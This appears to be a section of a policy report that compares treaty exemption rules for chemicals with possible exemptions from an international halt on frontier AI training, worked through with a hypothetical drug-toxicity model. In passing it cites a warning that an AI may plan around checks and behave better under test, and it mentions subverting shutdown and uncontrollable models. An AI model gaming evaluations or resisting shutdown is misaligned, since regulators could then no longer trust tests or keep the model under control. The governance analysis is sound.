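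Other proposals would concentrate large training runs in one place. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Bilge under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody, including the laboratory, could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cass-Beggs and others would ban the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) similarly combines a moratorium with a single international developer. Countries would not need national exemptions under these plans, but they would have to agree on what the shared laboratory should train.

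Two other proposals address how the halt itself would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The Sanders bill would pause advanced AI development until Congress establishes federal safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

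| Proposal | What has an end date | What happens without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Neither the halt nor a carve-out | The halt continues, and so, apparently, does any carve-out already granted |
| Finke | The halt, after five years | The halt apparently ends |
| Sanders bill | Neither the ban nor the pause | The pause continues until Congress acts |

Finke's expiry date has the opposite effect to an expiry date in the chemical conventions. When a Stockholm exemption expires, the ban applies again. If Finke's agreement expired, the limit on training would disappear, so a government that wanted to resume training would only have to refuse an extension.

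None of these proposals appears to draw on the Stockholm or Minamata conventions. Finke surveys eight treaty regimes, mostly on arms control, and the closest to Stockholm and Minamata is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. Scher and colleagues mention that protocol too, but as a treaty that led the United States to change its domestic law. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) takes principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The precedents in the literature review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) include nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison below is therefore this report's own inference from the Stockholm and Minamata rules.

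### A medical model under three rules

Suppose a halt takes effect on 1 January 2028 and bans training above 10^24 FLOP, except for a listed category of medical research. One country's health institute wants to train a model that predicts which experimental drugs are toxic. Training it would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the limit. The parties meet every two years, starting in June 2028, and decide by consensus.

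Under the Stockholm rule, the country registers by writing to the secretariat, and its exemption lasts until the end of 2032. The parties' last meeting before then is in June 2032, so the country must request an extension by June 2031, with a report justifying its continuing need. After a round of comments, the parties can grant up to five more years. If they grant all five, the country can apply again by June 2035 for a term beginning in 2038, and it can keep applying for as long as nobody objects.

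Under the Minamata rule, the country must register before the halt binds it and explain why it needs the exemption, which again ends in 2032. It can request an extension as late as April 2032. It must report what it has done and will do to stop needing the exemption, and provide information on alternatives. It would also have to provide a plan for securing or deleting the trained model, in place of a plan for mercury waste. The parties can extend the exemption only once, to the end of 2037 at the latest.

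Under the **DDT rule**, a country would notify the secretariat and decide for itself whether it lacked a safe, effective and affordable alternative. Every three years it would report how many models it had trained, how much computing power it had used and why. An expert group would advise the parties, who would review the need for such training at their meetings. Nobody would have to request or grant an extension, because the permission would have no end date.

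| | Stockholm rule | Minamata rule | DDT rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act for training to continue after 2032 | The country by June 2031, then all the parties | The country by April 2032, then all the parties | Nobody |
| Evidence owed | A report on continuing need | Progress, a plan to finish, alternatives and safe disposal | A report every three years |
| If the parties deadlock in June 2032 | Permission ends in December | Permission ends in December | Permission continues |
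| Latest possible end | None | End of 2037 | None |

The two rules also differ for countries that join late. A country that joined on 1 January 2031 could train until the end of 2035 under the Stockholm rule, but only until the end of 2032 under the Minamata rule. Minamata's fixed date would suit a halt better, because under the Stockholm rule a country with large data centres would gain from training freely outside the agreement and then joining with a full five-year exemption.

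### Approval before the first run

Under all three rules, the health institute could start training before anyone had examined its plans. This is a small risk under the chemical conventions because a government that registers for a firefighting foam exemption it doesn't need does little harm. A training exemption would be much easier to abuse. A developer that trained a general-purpose model on all the data it could collect could arguably call it a medical research model because the data included medical journals.

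Applicants for an AI training exemption would also need to provide different evidence. Stockholm and Minamata applicants must show why they need more time, but not that the chemical is safe, because the parties have already decided that it is harmful enough to restrict. Nobody can make a similar decision about a model that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but they use FLOP because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

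*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a better starting point. A developer might have to submit a safety case, as nuclear plant operators do. This is a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, and it would cover the model's expected abilities and risks, the developer's information security, and plans for testing. National regulators might eventually have to approve particular runs in advance. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer would also have to disclose all its training code and data and use only approved techniques.

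An applicant for an extension could offer better evidence than a first-time applicant, because inspectors could test the models it had already trained. But *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI laboratories, warns that an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it. Unlike a toxic chemical, a model might behave better during a test, so a clean test record would justify less confidence than a long series of chemical measurements.

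### Five-year terms and two-yearly meetings

A five-year term is very long for a training exemption. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. If the work could be divided evenly, 1,600 chips would take about a week, and the institute's larger run would take about five weeks. With the same chips, the institute could do about 50 such runs before its first exemption expired. An end date alone would be a weak limit, so the exemption would also need to cap the number of runs or the total computing power.

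The meetings are also slow compared with AI development. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, less than a third of the time between COPs. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. A government could therefore build a data centre, train a model and overtake a rival before the parties next met.

Even a fixed cap on computing power would allow more capable models over time as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two thirds each year. The table shows what this would mean for an exemption with a fixed limit if the trend continued.

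| Interval | Growth in what the same computing power achieves |
|---|---|
| 12 months, the Stockholm notice period | 3 times |
| 24 months, between two COPs | 9 times |
| 5 years, one exemption | 243 times |
| 10 years, Minamata's maximum | About 59,000 times |

With 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the institute could thus train a model at the end of 2032 as capable as one that would have needed about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028. The same entry in the register would then allow a far more powerful model than the kind the parties approved five years earlier.

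The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would slow this growth if it succeeded, because it would also restrict research into better training methods. But they do not assume that the restrictions would stop all progress. A single advance can also have a larger effect than several years of minor improvements. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

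The parties could respond by making exemptions shorter, perhaps six months or a single run, and lowering the computing limit each year. A standing council could decide on them, because expiry dates don't require a large conference every two years. But frequent renewals would give every objecting government more chances to demand something in return. The institute would also find it hard to hire staff and plan clinical work if its permission might end every few months. Approving the programme for a longer period, and each run separately, would avoid some of these problems.

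### The model that remains

An expired Stockholm exemption leaves at most some old stock to dispose of. When a training exemption expires, the institute stops training but still has the model. The model consists of numbers called weights, which anyone with access can copy in full.

A halt that covered only training would still allow the use of existing models, much as Minamata's product bans let clinics keep their mercury thermometers. Unlike the thermometers, which eventually break, a model's weights do not wear out, and thousands of people could use copies of them at once.

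Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Their draft instead limits further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP. They also warn that once someone has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. Their draft does not attempt this because it aims to stop training before such a model exists. But an exemption for training above 10^24 FLOP could produce one.

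The institute could also keep changing its model after the exemption ended. The draft allows runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval, and 16 chips could complete one in about a week. These runs could not rebuild the model, but they could adapt it to tasks unrelated to drug safety.

The deadline might even encourage companies to train more dangerous models. A company that expected to lose its exemption in December 2032 would have good reason to train the largest model it could that autumn. Finke identifies a similar problem with a halt that ends on a fixed date, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend the preceding months preparing to expand.

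An exemption would therefore need conditions that still applied after it expired. The institute might have to keep the weights in a monitored facility, use them only for drug research and never publish them. If the parties refused an extension because the model had proved dangerous, the institute might have to delete the weights. The agency proposed in the Sanders bill would have some similar powers. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*.

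Deletion of a model's weights would be hard to verify. An inspector can weigh a stock of mercury but cannot prove that nobody has kept a copy of the weights. The parties would have to control the weights from the first day of training, because by the time an exemption expired it could be too late to find every copy.

### What would count as an alternative

Parties to the chemical conventions consider whether something else can do the same job as the exempted chemical. A test can show, for example, whether a foam without PFOA puts out a fuel fire. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats identifiable alternative technologies as one of the conditions that allowed the Montreal Protocol to succeed.

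A larger AI model has no substitute in quite this sense, because it will nearly always do something better than a smaller one. If "alternative" meant "equally capable model", no applicant would ever have one and every exemption would qualify for renewal. The parties would need to start from the medical purpose. The institute could name a result, such as identifying a certain share of toxic drugs before human trials, and then explain why it could not achieve it by:

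- using an existing model, which a halt on training would still allow;
- training a narrower model below 10^24 FLOP;
- adapting an existing model within the 10^23 limit;
- using conventional laboratory tests, or a model shared by an international laboratory.

The institute should have to set the target before it trained anything. Otherwise it could always point to a task that only its newest model could perform. The parties would also have to decide how much delay or extra cost was acceptable. For example, laboratory tests might identify the same toxic drugs three years later than a model would, and patients could be harmed in the meantime.

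Better training methods could create an alternative without any effort by the institute. If the computing power needed to train a given model kept falling by two thirds a year, a run five times over the limit in January 2028 would fit under it by about mid-2029. The institute could argue that its exemption was therefore harmless, since everyone would soon be able to train the same model legally. But a model is not safe just because it takes fewer FLOP to train, so the general limit would have become too high and the parties would have to lower it for everyone.

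The Montreal Protocol shows why the parties should examine alternatives too. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* cites the move from CFCs to safer HFCs as a success. The move did help the ozone layer, but HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Similarly, a smaller model trained with a more efficient method could stay within the limit on computing power and be as dangerous as a larger one.

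### Applicants whose consent the agreement needs

Most countries that lost a chemical exemption could not have made the convention fail by leaving. A halt on AI training would depend far more on two members, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, so an agreement that lacked either country would achieve little.

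If the institute were American, China could veto its extension under a consensus rule. But the United States could threaten to leave, and China would have to decide whether blocking one medical model was worth risking the entire halt. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the other members could act to stop the departing state from keeping the means to build superintelligence. Finke suggests only four months' notice, and would allow withdrawal only for extraordinary events. Longer notice would make the threat less useful, provided the departing country obeyed the rules until its withdrawal took effect.

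The two governments might also approve each other's requests, even if neither thought the other's case was good. China could accept the American drug model in return for an exemption for its own medical or industrial model. In the chemical conventions, governments that hold no exemption and want nothing in return can object, as the African Group did in 2025. Under the MIRI draft, countries outside the Executive Council could join a debate if the council invited them, but they could not veto the result.

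This would also weaken the Minamata rule's final date. Changing a Minamata phase-out date requires a conference of more than 150 parties to amend the convention, whereas the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council amend the agreement by consensus. If the United States and China both wanted to train past 2037, the two governments could change the date on their own. A final date would be much harder to change if amending it required the consent of countries that had no exemptions.

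New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, gives some idea of how two powerful countries handle an extension. Finke recounts that a month before the treaty was due to expire, they renewed it for five years, and that Russia later suspended its participation. A laboratory waiting for a decision made that late would not know until the last few weeks whether it had to stop.

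An independent scientific body could help by publishing its view of each request before the governments began to bargain. The governments could still ignore that view, but only publicly. A joint laboratory would go further, because no single country would own the resulting model. Finke doubts that states would readily create one, because it would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any one member.

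*Who Can Say No?* warns that a laboratory told to stop valuable work may restructure or move to another jurisdiction. The warning concerns voluntary contracts, but a treaty would have the same problem if some countries with enough chips remained outside it. The exemption holder's own government might then press for an extension to avoid losing the laboratory.

### The case for copying the design

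A halt agreement that allowed exemptions without end dates would probably accumulate them. A laboratory, a ministry and perhaps a group of patients would want to keep each one, and the MIRI draft would apparently let a council member protect its own exemption with a veto. With an expiry date, an exemption ends unless the government that benefits applies again and the others consent.

The chemical conventions show that exemptions can expire quietly. Governments let 56 Stockholm exemptions end without requesting an extension. Some of those uses had already disappeared, but removing old permissions is still worthwhile. An unused permission to train a large model would be particularly bad to leave in force, because a future government could use it for a model the original parties never imagined.

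Regular expiry would also make the parties reconsider old decisions when they know more. In 2028 they might approve the drug model because nobody had seen a model of that kind do anything dangerous. By 2032 they could have test results, accident reports and a clearer idea of whether the exemption had produced any useful medicine. If it had produced none, the institute would struggle to justify another five years.

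Exemptions might also persuade more countries to join. A government that had invested heavily in medical AI could accept a halt more easily if it had several years to finish a programme. Publishing a final date would show the other parties that the country's advantage was temporary.

### The case against

An expiry date limits how long an activity lasts. This makes sense for pollution, which usually does more damage the longer it continues. If the parties wrongly allow a factory to use PFOA for five years, they can still prevent some of the harm by refusing a sixth. But an expiry date wouldn't help with a wrongly exempted training run that produces an uncontrollable model in its fifth week, because the parties wouldn't meet to consider renewal until 2032.

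Scher and colleagues argue that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If so, the important decision is whether to permit a run at all, and the chemical conventions offer little help with it. Their first exemptions need no approval, and in 2025 their COPs granted extensions on thin evidence. It would be reckless to be that lenient with large training runs.

A list of exempt purposes could do harm, because developers could word their project descriptions to match it. Once the parties to an AI agreement had reopened the list for one overlooked use, as the Stockholm parties did for UV-328 in aircraft, other industries would ask for the same treatment. An exemption for medical research would be especially hard to end. The DDT debate shows how hard it is to withdraw a permission when its defenders can say that people will die without it. Defenders of an AI model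 for drug discovery could say the same, and they might be right.

These objections are convincing against automatic five-year registration for large training runs, but much weaker against time-limited exemptions that also require inspectors to approve each run. The drug institute would then need a safety case for each model, and it could not start another run after its exemption expired. Supporters of an absolute ban would still reject this, because an inspector could mistakenly approve a dangerous run on the first day of the exemption.
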